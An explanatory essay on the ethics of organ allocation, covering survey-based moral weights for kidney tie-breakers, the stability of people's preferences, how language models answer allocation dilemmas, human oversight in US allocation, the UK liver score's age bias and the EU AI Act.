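Freedman and colleagues wanted to use public opinion to settle such ties. They first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, which facts about patients an allocation policy should and should not consider. Age had 80 mentions in favor and 10 against, though the instructions had used age as an example. Health-related behavior, such as diet and drug use, had 53 in favor and 5 against, and general health had 44 and 9. The researchers chose to keep only these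 three, although dependents (18 and 5) and criminal records (9 and 4) also had more support than opposition.

A second group of 289 people then chose between patients who differed in three ways. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These traits make eight possible patients, and every participant judged all 28 possible pairs.

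### From choices to weights

To turn the 8,092 answers into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Each patient has a score, and the chance that a random participant chooses patient A over patient B is:

score of A ÷ (score of A + score of B)

Suppose 100 people compare Ruth, Walter and Martin, the hypothetical candidates from earlier sections, in pairs. Of these people, 63 choose Ruth over Walter, 72 choose Ruth over Martin, and 58 choose Walter over Martin. These results come from an illustration by Freedman and colleagues. The scores that best fit these results are 1 for Ruth, 0.57 for Walter and 0.40 for Martin.

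| Pair | Chose the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth or Walter | 63% | 1 ÷ 1.57 = 64% |
| Ruth or Martin | 72% | 1 ÷ 1.40 = 71% |
| Walter or Martin | 58% | 0.57 ÷ 0.97 = 59% |

The fit is close but not exact, because the model has only two numbers to adjust (Ruth's score stays at 1) and three results to match.

A score reflects how many people choose a patient, not how strongly they feel. If 95 of 100 people thought Ruth had a very slightly better claim than Walter, her score would be 19 times his, even though nobody thought her claim was 19 times as strong. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters for their survey scores.

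| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | In remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | In remission | 6% | 0.003 |

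In a second version of the model, each characteristic multiplies the score by a fixed amount. Being 70 instead of 30 multiplies it by about 0.09, frequent past drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer in remission by 0.29, so drinking lowered a patient's score more than the cancer did. The published table seems to list this version's scores beside the wrong patients. The multipliers given here assume that the scores follow the patients' original numbering, and under that assumption the multipliers are consistent with one another.

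The adapted software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number. It would therefore never give up a transplant to help a patient whom the public preferred.

In simulations of five years of matching, both the standard and the adapted software found a match for about 62 percent of pairs. The standard version treated all eight kinds of patient alike, while the adapted one matched the most popular kind nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that were hard to match by blood type, such as those with a type O patient. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order hardly changed the results, so uncertainty about what the sizes of the scores mean made little difference here.

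That reassurance does not apply to kidneys from deceased donors. A single kidney gives one transplant whoever receives it, so every candidate on a match run is tied by the software's definition, and a tie-breaker would decide the entire order. If a committee added the scores to points for waiting time or antibodies, the size of the scores would matter a great deal. The surveys described the ordinary waiting list to participants, but the researchers applied the answers to an exchange.

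Freedman and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and advise against using their weights on real patients. They say a real system would need more than two possible patient ages, expert advice on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer, and input from patients, donors and hospital staff.

### People who answer differently on another day

Three of Freedman's co-authors later helped to test whether people's choices are stable enough to rely on. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the pairs in every session, shuffling the order of the patients and of the facts about them to disguise the repetition. The samples were small. Only 19 of the 30 people in the first study and 52 of the 82 in the second answered enough questions to be included.

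When one patient was better off on nearly every fact, people gave the same answer more than 99 percent of the time. In one difficult pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, had one elderly dependent, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week afterward and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years, could work 40 hours and was obese. Participants chose patient A 52.9 percent of the time. The average participant gave an answer different from their usual one about 14 percent of the time.

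That means a person's answers to the same pair would differ between two occasions about one time in five, which is close to the rate at which transplant doctors reversed themselves when UNOS repeated simulated offers a week later. In the second study, only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time a pair was repeated.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason people changed their answers. On the difficult pairs, they took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average compared with 9.1. Answers changed most when a person's other choices implied that the two patients had almost equal claims.

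Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 80 percent of the time, only a little more than the 73 percent for models of two different people. A model fitted to 60 answers will contain some error, so the researchers ran the same test on a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule. Those models agreed 89 percent of the time, so real people were less consistent than the simulated one.

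This instability is a less serious problem for a national policy than for software meant to reproduce one person's values, such as those of the surgeon on call. If people waver at random, their errors largely cancel out in a big enough sample, and the survey will still show that opinion on patients A and B is almost evenly split. Boerstler and colleagues studied the stability of individuals' judgments, not those of the public as a whole. The instability is also a problem for a tie-breaker, because people are least reliable when patients have nearly equal claims, which is when a tie-breaker is most useful.

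### Thresholds, shortcuts and changes of mind

A survey records which patient someone chose but not why. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public between January and July 2024, asking them to talk through their reasons as they chose between patients.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise gave a fact more weight at some values than at others. Several cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

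The usual models cannot represent such reasoning. They multiply the number of dependents by a fixed weight, so going from no children to one counts as much as going from one to two. If someone cares only about the first step, a model fitted to their choices will give that step too little weight and wrongly give weight to the second. The models also assume that each fact counts the same whatever the others are, but two participants thought dependents mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

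People also took shortcuts. They ignored small differences, counted the points in each patient's favor, or relied on one fact when the rest seemed to cancel out. Faced with the same difficult pair, one participant chose the patient who would gain more years of life and another chose the patient who had waited longer, each relying on that fact alone.

While explaining themselves, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about which facts were relevant. One first said that working hours should not count, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. After one choice, a participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Six participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some said that more information might change them.

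Of the 20 participants, 13 thought artificial intelligence could be useful in kidney allocation, but 17 urged caution and recommended substantial human oversight. Some worried about errors, bias against marginalized groups or a lack of empathy. Others were attracted to an impartial machine, including one who hoped to follow the computer's answer and "not have to feel regret or guilt about it". Interviews with 20 volunteers recruited online cannot show how common these opinions are. They are better evidence about how people reason, because if even a few people use thresholds, a model without thresholds will misdescribe them.

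Keswani and colleagues suggest combining weights with explicit rules, and adding short interviews to surveys. For public policy, they point to citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue at length before reaching a view. These would let people change their minds before their answers are recorded.

### Telling a change of view from noise

Someone who chooses differently in the second week may have thought harder about the question or may be bored. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, November 2025) is a larger study of the same problem. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session again had 60 pairs of patients, now described by eight facts, and repeated six of the pairs twice.

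People departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when each patient had several points in their favor. Models fitted to different sessions from the same person also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart in time.

The researchers then divided participants by how consistent their answers and their fitted models were. Among the 147 people above the median on both measures, choices came to depend on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Suppose a participant begins by weighing dependents, waiting time and years of life gained, and by the fourth session considers only years gained. Her choices would look the same whether she had concluded that nothing else should count or had grown tired of reading eight facts about each patient. A model ought to follow her later answers if she changed her mind, but her earlier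 answers are the better guide if she was tired.

Another 153 people were below the median on both measures. The importance they gave to different facts changed considerably from session to session, and they answered faster than people whose models were steadier, which suggests they deliberated less. Models trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most consistent group. In three of four tests, errors also became more frequent as participants answered more questions after the training session.

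Some of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can correctly predict two opposite answers to the same question. But the growing errors suggest that some people's views, or at least their ways of answering, drifted, since purely random wavering would not make a model worse over time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that records of choices cannot show which changes should count, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons. Their study covered only days or weeks, while a national ranking rule may stay in force for a decade.

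### Language models and the same dilemmas

A large language model can answer these questions without a survey, since its training text contains much human moral opinion. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' answers with those people gave to the same questions in earlier studies. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have superseded all nine, and no similar test of their successors seems to have appeared, so the results may not apply to the models people use now.

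In the first test, each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. The patients differed in one or more of age, drinks per day and number of dependents. Among people, 17.31 percent of answers went against the majority. For the eight models with published figures, the equivalent share ranged from 0.24 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6.19 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. A system that ranks patients should treat identical cases identically, so it shouldn't choose the less popular patient 17 percent of the time. But if a committee used a language model to find out what the public thinks, such uniform answers would hide that about one person in six disagrees.

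The models mostly shared the human preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers but diverged on dependents. Most people favored the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favor the patient with fewer. Describing patient B before patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient in five of the 14 cases, but none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences.

Dickerson and colleagues next used the eight patients from the 2020 survey and compared 30 runs of each model with the answers of the 289 human participants. All the models matched people's choices of the two most deserving and the two least deserving patients. For the four patients in between, several models' choices depended on a single fact. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age first too, but many preferred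 a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer.

Even these priorities could depend on how the researchers asked the questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking ahead of age when their earlier answers remained in the conversation, but reversed the order when each question started a new conversation. A patient's rank should not depend on whether the software has just compared two other people.

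The third test used pairs from the stability studies. Dickerson and colleagues give the human sample as 150 people, but Boerstler and colleagues report recruiting 112. The models chose the same patient as the majority on the easy pairs, where more than 90 percent of people typically agreed, but on the contested pairs most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and to working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time.

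The researchers also let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option across most questions, but the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more than the other models, though much less than people. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", affected a few models somewhat, but all of them remained decisive. A doctor who asked one of these models about a close case would probably have received a firm recommendation, even though many people would have hesitated.

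### What further training repaired

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behavior. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models using data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. They trained the models on 30 of each person's answers and tested them on the other 10.

Qwen 3 14B did best, predicting 58 percent of people's choices before the extra training and 77 percent afterward. When people could also choose to flip a coin, its accuracy rose from 45 to 66 percent. The other three models improved by about 13 to 17 percentage points on each version of the task. All four also moved closer to people's average preferences about drinking and dependents.

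A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by asking yes-or-no questions, reached 78 percent on the first version and 64 percent on the second. The language model's knowledge of the world therefore gave it little or no advantage in predicting these choices, and an outsider can check a small decision tree far more easily than a language model. None of the programs could have scored perfectly, because people disagree with one another and with their own earlier answers.

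Fine-tuning taught the models roughly how often people are undecided, but not what makes a case hard. More than 60 percent of the models' coin flips came on questions where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin.

### The case for a learned model

Supporters of using algorithms point out that doctors disagree about the same kidney, and that a person may decide differently when tired. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) argue that there is good reason to expect software to apply values more consistently and impartially than people do. They add that if it did prove more accurate and consistent, refusing to use it could be an ethical problem.

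In a 2022 online survey, most UK participants supported using artificial intelligence to allocate livers. They thought accuracy, consistency and impartiality mattered more than empathy or being able to interpret the decision. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT to allocate livers, its answers were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory.

Consistency is a good argument against deciding each case by intuition, but it does little to favor a learned model over a published points table, which already gives the same result for the same facts.

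The argument from bias is more specific to learned models. In *How AI Can AID Bioethics* (2021), the philosophers Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg argue that such software could improve moral judgments by avoiding ignorance, confusion and bias, which are common sources of error. They use kidney allocation as their test case. Sinnott-Armstrong also co-authored the 2020 tie-breaker and the three studies on stability and reasoning.

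Freedman and colleagues describe one way to limit racial bias in a model of people's moral judgments. If researchers leave race out of the patients' descriptions, the model cannot learn to use it directly, even if some participants would have. They admit that subtler biases may remain, for example if participants favor patients with a characteristic that is more common in one racial group than another.

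A third argument concerns who chooses the values. Software that applies a single moral theory needs someone to pick it, and philosophers do not agree on one. Software trained only on examples may make predictions that nobody can explain. The 2020 method falls between these approaches. People first name the facts that ought to matter, and the model learns only how much each one counts. This gives the public more direct influence on the weights than it had in the draft US score, where committee members set limits and an optimizer chose the weights within them.

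### The case against

A popular judgment can still be unjust. Participants in the 2020 survey penalized past drinking more than past cancer, but majority support for a penalty does not resolve the objections to ranking patients by their conduct. Averaging the answers may also hide minority views, a concern that Boerstler and colleagues take from earlier work on combining moral preferences. People with kidney failure are a very small share of the public, so a representative survey would include few of the people the rule affects most.

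The actual samples were less suitable, consisting mainly of Americans who answer online surveys for pay, had nothing at stake and spent a few seconds on each pair. Doctors or patients might answer differently, though it is not obvious that doctors should make the final decision. Freedman and colleagues point out that medical training does not help anyone decide how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

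Fitting a model to choices also discards the reasons for them, and a reason can determine whether a preference is acceptable. In the 2025 interviews, some people counted heavy drinking against a patient because they doubted that the patient would take care of the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the disease. A doctor could check the first reason but not the second. Both groups would choose the lighter drinker, so the model would combine their answers into one weight. A patient who had stopped drinking years ago could not find out which judgment had lowered their rank.

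A committee's vote can also combine different reasons, but the committee has to publish a proposal, answer comments and defend its choice, as the OPTN did when patients objected to Life Years From Transplant. Developers of a learned model can explain how they calculated a weight, but a patient who is passed over for a kidney does not have to accept "most participants chose the other patient" as a reason.

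If doctors began to rely on such a model, it might also change the judgments it was supposed to reflect. Boerstler and colleagues cite a study by Chan and colleagues in which people's kidney choices varied with the kind of feedback they received and its source. If researchers later surveyed doctors who had used the model in order to update it, they might partly be measuring the effect of its earlier advice.

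These objections to letting the model rank patients are much weaker against using it as evidence of what people think. A committee could compare its own weights with the public's and examine any large difference. It might find that it had undervalued something, such as waiting time, or it might decide that the public was wrong about past drinking and explain why it was not adopting the public's view.

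## What human oversight consists of and who answers for the result

Surveys and simulations can inform a ranking rule, but people must adopt it, enter the patients' data, respond to organ offers and deal with cases the rule's designers did not foresee. A person at one of these steps provides human oversight only if they can understand what the software produces, change or stop it, and answer for the result.

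### Where people can change the outcome

The table describes US practice as it now stands.

| Step | Who acts | On what grounds | What the record contains | Does the patient learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | OPTN committees and board, overseen by HRSA | Federal law, simulations, public comments | Published proposals, comments and policy text | Yes, if they look for it |
| Entering data | OPO staff for the donor; the transplant program and its laboratory for the candidate | Tests, medical records, and judgment about which antibodies matter | Entries in the national system | Seldom, apart from notices about waiting time lost to the old eGFR equation |
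| Granting an exception (urgent status) | The candidate's surgeon and kidney specialist | Loss of all usual access to dialysis | Written certification, which the kidney committee reviews afterward | The candidate probably does; those who drop a place do not |
| Accepting an offer | A surgeon or kidney specialist, or a filter the program has set | Quality of the kidney, the patient's health, the hospital's capacity | The answer and a reason for refusal | Often not |
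| Bypassing the list | An OPO coordinator, then the hospital that takes the kidney | The OPO's own view that the kidney may go unused | A bypass code or typed reason, sometimes neither | No, and the patient's hospital may not know either |
| Auditing afterward | HRSA and the OPTN's standards committee | Complaints and patterns in match-run records | A public dashboard and reports on each OPO | Only totals, not whether an OPO skipped them |

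Changes to the allocation rules get more scrutiny than decisions about individual patients. A committee that wants to change a weight in the allocation formula has to publish a proposal and respond to comments, while a coordinator can skip Walter, the hypothetical 62-year-old, by entering a three-digit code.

The people who write the allocation rule also have to check the software they use to test it. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (Temple, 2024) describes simulations in which the draft score sent kidneys much farther to reach children. The kidney and pediatric committees suspected that the simulator overestimated how often a program would accept a distant kidney for a child. The MIT group reran it assuming that no program would accept a kidney for a child from more than 250 nautical miles away. In that run, children received almost as many transplants as under current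 policy, and the kidneys traveled about as far as they do now.

MIT also found that cutting the weight for children from 15 to about 12 percent would reduce the median distance from 500 to about 300 nautical miles without lowering their access below today's level. The committee kept the higher weight because it feared that children would get fewer transplants. The weight fell to 10 percent when MIT later rebalanced the whole score around a much larger weight for CPRA. The clinicians exposed a weakness in the simulation because they knew how transplant programs behave. The committee's decision to keep the higher weight is more debatable, but it published its reasons and asked for comments.

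### The proposed Kidney Review Board

A US candidate who is in danger but does not meet the written definition of medical urgency currently has no panel to ask for an exception. As part of continuous distribution, the kidney committee supported a national review board that could grant exceptions, but the board has not been created because HRSA paused the project.

The board would begin with 40 reviewers, at least a third of them with expertise in treating children. Transplant programs would nominate one reviewer each, first come, first served. The recommended qualifications are clinical, including at least five years' experience after training, so the board would have no lay member, unlike Britain's exemptions panel.

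A program would submit a written justification, and OPTN staff would remove anything that identified the patient. Software would then assign seven reviewers without conflicts of interest. If a reviewer had not voted within three days, the case would go to someone else. The case would close once there was a majority or after five days, whichever came first. A tie or fewer than two votes would count as approval.

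After a refusal, the program could appeal to the reviewers who had voted against it, and then to a 12-member appeal body with 14 days to decide. If that body could not gather three votes in time, the request would succeed by default.

The board could hear exception requests on only two attributes, medical urgency and the safety net for liver recipients whose kidneys fail. An exception would raise the candidate's rating on that attribute without changing the attribute's weight. Programs could not request exceptions on waiting time, CPRA, longevity matching or any other attribute.

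Suppose Martin, the hypothetical 55-year-old with diabetes, develops advanced heart disease. His doctors doubt that he will survive another year of dialysis, but he can still receive it through an arm, so he does not meet the current definition of urgency. Under the framework, his program could request an exception, and he would have the full urgency rating while reviewers considered the request. Under draft policy A2, his score for a kidney with a KDPI of 60 would rise from 0.022 to 0.118, putting him ahead of Walter and even 12-year-old Sofia.

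If the reviewers refused and the program used both appeals, Martin could keep that priority for about 34 days: five for the first vote, five to appeal, five for the second vote, five to appeal again and 14 for the final decision. He might receive a kidney before the refusal became final. Temple notes that the committee still had to discuss a limit on transplants under a status the board had denied.

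Acting first and reviewing later makes sense for patients who could die during the review. The defaults also protect a candidate from reviewers who are too busy to vote. But the defaults all favor the applicant, and nobody represents the person who loses a place. Reviewers would come from programs that may soon want exceptions themselves, which could make them lenient. Under the pre-2021 system, the doctors who had to agree were competing for the same kidneys and had a reason to refuse.

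The narrow scope limits the harm lenient reviewers could do, but it would also leave an unusually fit 60-year-old with no way to argue that their EPTS score is wrong.

### When discretion helps and when it restores favoritism

A person can improve a decision by using facts the formula lacks. If Walter has a fever on the night of an offer, or the surgeon finds a damaged artery in the kidney, following the ranking would harm him. No committee could list every such fact in advance.

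Expert knowledge is more dangerous when the expert can also choose who benefits. A surgeon who declines a kidney for Walter does not decide who gets it next, because the offer moves down the match run. She may be too cautious or may undervalue patients like him, but she cannot use the refusal to steer the kidney to a friend at another hospital. A coordinator who bypasses the list can choose the hospital, which can then choose the patient. The coordinator and the hospital may have good medical reasons, but a fixed ranking was meant to keep individuals from making this kind of choice.

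HRSA's demand that OPOs offer each kidney to a named patient fits this distinction. It leaves doctors free to decline an offer but removes most of the freedom to choose a recipient. A faster route for kidneys at risk of going unused could also fit, as long as it followed published rules for which patient came next.

Fixed rules can also be unfair. Laboratories applied the race adjustment in eGFR consistently, so the error affected every Black patient whose result they adjusted. A doctor who noticed the problem in one patient could not have corrected the national rule on their own. Discretion over individual cases is therefore a poor substitute for a way to challenge the rule.

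Three safeguards matter most for exceptions that do pick a beneficiary. The criteria should exist before the case arises, the person who decides should have no stake in it, and the record should be detailed enough for someone else to test the reason. The proposed board would meet the first condition only in part, because it would exist to consider cases that the definition had missed, and it would meet the second imperfectly.

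### Responsibility, explanation and appeal

*Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, *Transplant International*, April 2026) sets out the position of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, a professional body. It argues that software should augment clinicians' expertise, not replace it. It says clinicians should understand what a tool does, which patients' data it was built on and where it performs badly, and should check that regulators have approved it. A group of clinicians, ethicists, engineers and patient representatives agreed on the wording through discussion, without a formal vote. The paper is better evidence of professional opinion than of which safeguards work.

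Its division of duties suits a tool that advises on one patient's care. Suppose a forecast predicts a better kidney for Walter within eight months, his surgeon declines the one on offer, and he dies in the tenth month. The surgeon should answer for how she used the forecast, including whether she asked him what he wanted. But she cannot answer for the forecast's accuracy if its developers have not published how accurate it is. The developers should answer for that, and the hospital should answer for whether she had time to consider the offer properly.

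The OPTN's committees and board are responsible for the ranking. They can explain and change the rule, and HRSA can make them do so. A surgeon who signs an acceptance form is not accountable for Walter's place in the ranking, because she did not choose the weight given to waiting time. Calling her "the human in the loop" would blame her for an order she has no power over.

Software that changes after approval complicates oversight further. Kourounis and colleagues explain that European regulators authorize a fixed version of a model and review later updates. A model that keeps learning from new cases does not fit this procedure. If an acceptance model retrained itself every night on hospitals' latest refusals, no regulator would have examined the version in use the next morning.

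Models whose predictions come with explanations still need to be tested for accuracy. Explanations are often proposed as the remedy for opaque models, and some methods show which facts contributed most to a prediction, for example that a donor's age accounted for most of a kidney's predicted risk. But Kourounis and colleagues cite evidence of an "explainability paradox", in which an explanation makes clinicians more confident in a wrong output and so worsens their decisions.

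Patients, by contrast, need an explanation so they can decide whether to object. An opaque but accurate forecast might be acceptable when Walter and his surgeon are considering one offer, provided he agrees to its use. A ranking settles competing claims among strangers who have not agreed to it, so the case for rules that anyone can inspect is stronger, even if they are somewhat less accurate. Walter should be able to learn which class he is in, which facts put him there and what would have moved him up.

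An explanation is of limited use if no one can change the result. In the US, a transplant program can correct a wrong date or laboratory value, and anyone can comment on a proposed policy. Neither option fits a patient whose data are correct but whom the rule serves badly, and the proposed board would help only some of these patients.

### Losing the skill to disagree

Doctors can oversee software only as long as they can judge a kidney without it. Kourounis and colleagues warn of "deskilling", in which clinicians lose abilities they hand over to software, and "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on a tool before they have learned the task. They think clinicians are most inclined to defer to software when they are inexperienced or under time pressure. Both conditions often apply when a junior doctor takes an offer at night.

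Offer filters could erode clinicians' skill in judging kidneys, even without any advanced technology. At a program whose filters remove half of all offers, trainees see few doubtful kidneys and so get little practice telling the usable ones from the bad. If the program later wants to accept more of these kidneys, it may lack people who know how to choose them. However, filters also free time that senior staff could use for teaching. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on skill in kidney transplantation.

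The position paper recommends structured training and periodic "AI-off" practice. Doctors could judge past kidney offers without KDPI or a forecast, compare their answers with colleagues', and then check what happened to each kidney. This would test the doctors and the software together.

### What German patients expect

*Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* (Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues, May 2026) reports 36 telephone interviews with kidney recipients at one German transplant center. Relatives or other support persons joined 21 of the interviews. The recipients were 37 to 74 years old, 22 were men, and 26 had received their transplant more than ten years earlier. All had a working transplant with an eGFR below 30, so they had reason to worry about losing it. The decision support software predicts the risk of that loss over the next 360 days.

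Thirty participants said they trusted their physician more than the software on final treatment decisions, six had mixed views, and nobody trusted the software more. But only five were rather pessimistic about artificial intelligence in health care, while 15 were rather optimistic and 16 had mixed feelings. Many hoped that it would detect a risk their doctor had missed.

Their main worries were a loss of "human touch" (raised by 29) and less personal treatment (raised by 28). (The paper's text and table disagree on some counts; the counts here come from the table.) Thirty-one felt they knew too little about how the software worked, and the same number wanted more openness about how it reached its recommendations. Twenty-two wanted the software to be part of shared decisions, and one support person suggested looking at the screen together with the doctor. A 38-year-old woman wanted the doctor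 to ask whether she had understood and agreed, but added, "I don't think I will be asked that."

Sassi and colleagues propose a leaflet, like the one in a box of medicine, that would state the software's purpose, data and limits, how well it works for different groups, and who is accountable for the final decision. A leaflet for an offer forecast would have to include the accuracy figures that UNOS does not give in its description of the tool.

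These findings come from the first round of interviews in a longer study at a single center, and they concern follow-up care for people who already have a transplanted kidney. They do not show what people on a waiting list think about ranking. The British participants who put accuracy and impartiality above empathy in the liver survey by Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues also worried about dehumanized care and missed nuance. The two results are compatible, because a patient may want a doctor who knows them to decide on their treatment and also want the system that compares them with strangers to work without personal knowledge of anyone.

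### How the British liver score disadvantaged younger patients

In 2018 Britain replaced its regional systems for allocating livers with a national score, the Transplant Benefit Score. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that it uses 28 facts about the donor and patient to predict survival with the offered liver and without a transplant. The patient's score is the difference between the two predictions, and the liver is offered first to the patient with the highest score.

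The score counts only the first five years, because its developers had no longer follow-up data readily available, so it leaves out the later years that younger patients stand to gain. About 85 percent of recipients survive all five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is roughly 4.5 years for most groups. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how soon a patient would die without one.

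Suppose a 28-year-old would live an average of 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and a 62-year-old only two. With 4.5 years each after surgery, the younger patient gains one year and the older one 2.5, so the older patient comes first. If the full gains were 30 years and ten, a lifetime calculation would reverse the order. (All of these figures are invented except the 4.5.)

In 2015, three years before the score came into use, a patient group warned that the cap would underestimate how much younger patients stood to gain. The designers kept the cap. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the designers may not have realized how severe its effect would be.

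The issue reached the wider public in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors did not understand it, and health service staff repeatedly told her that she would not either. She found that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal. She could see how it treated age by using a web calculator that Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, had built with his team. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. A 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

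The score also wrongly predicted that patients with cancer would live longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients who did not have cancer, probably because the developers had built separate models from different groups of patients. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score. A revision in 2022 addressed this but left the five-year cap in place.

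Follow-up studies found that the new system saved more lives than the old one. Narayanan and colleagues suspect the improvement came from measuring need better or from national sharing, not from predicting benefit. They suggest collecting longer-term data, adjusting the score to produce a fairer spread of ages, or, as their least preferred option, removing age from the score. When they wrote in 2024, the advisory group with power over the score had not published the minutes of its May meeting, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting on the age bias.

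### What carries over to kidneys

The only survival forecast in the US kidney ranking, EPTS, favors younger candidates, so the same bias does not arise there. A ranking based on five-year need would also make little sense for kidneys, because dialysis keeps most candidates alive.

A short time horizon can mislead in other parts of the kidney system, however. The KDPI-EPTS survival benefit estimator also covers only five years. Many 30-year-olds would live that long on dialysis, so the calculator may show them only a small benefit from a transplant that could add many years after that. The optimizer behind the draft kidney weights was set to minimize graft failures within one year, but the one-year failure rate is a poor guide to whether a child's transplant will last for decades.

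The liver score shows that the outcome an algorithm predicts can matter more than its inputs, such as race or age, which are often the focus of debate. A committee reviewing a kidney tool should therefore ask what outcome it predicts, over what period, and whether that is what patients care about.

The history of the liver score also shows the limits of consultation. The patient group identified the fault correctly and through official channels, but did not get it corrected. Unlike the opponents of Life Years From Transplant, it had no published forecast by age to cite. A public calculator gives individual patients something similar, since anyone can work out an EPTS from four facts, but seeing one's place in a match run would require data about everyone else.

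### Is a kidney ranking covered by the EU's AI Act?

The European Union's AI Act puts extensive duties on makers and users of high-risk systems, including using representative data, keeping technical documentation and ensuring effective human oversight. It is not settled whether these duties will apply to kidney rankings.

The Act covers software that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover a points table written by a committee, like Eurotransplant's. A statistical formula fitted to patient records, such as EPTS, would be harder to classify if a European body adopted it.

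Lawyers disagree about how the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat such formulas. According to Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*, the guidelines exclude simple prediction systems that use only basic statistical estimation. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* reads the exclusion more narrowly and concludes that the definition covers logistic regression when it helps to make decisions about people. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic in the guidelines' examples and considers their treatment of rules written by people contradictory. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which make the final decision.

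Software that counts as AI can be high-risk in two ways. One is to be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Kourounis and colleagues expect nearly all transplant-related AI to fall into this group, including software for tissue typing and for individual diagnosis and treatment. Software that orders a national list is less obviously a medical device.

The second way is through a list of sensitive uses, which includes deciding who gets essential public services. The European Commission gives as examples a system that distributes limited home-care hours among eligible people and one that prioritizes patients in an emergency department. Ranking patients for a scarce kidney closely resembles both, but this comparison is an inference, not a ruling.

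The Act exempts some narrow tasks. In the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tool that averages a student's grades is exempt, but one that assigns school places by address, siblings and capacity is not, because it profiles the applicants. A kidney ranking would probably count as profiling too, because it evaluates each patient's health. The school example makes the definition harder to apply, since assigning places by such criteria sounds much like applying a rule that people wrote.

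A surgeon's right to decline would not change the classification. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that high-risk systems must have human involvement, and that having it does not remove them from the category. The two routes give patients different rights. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on systems in the list of sensitive uses, but not of decisions based on systems that are high-risk only as medical devices.

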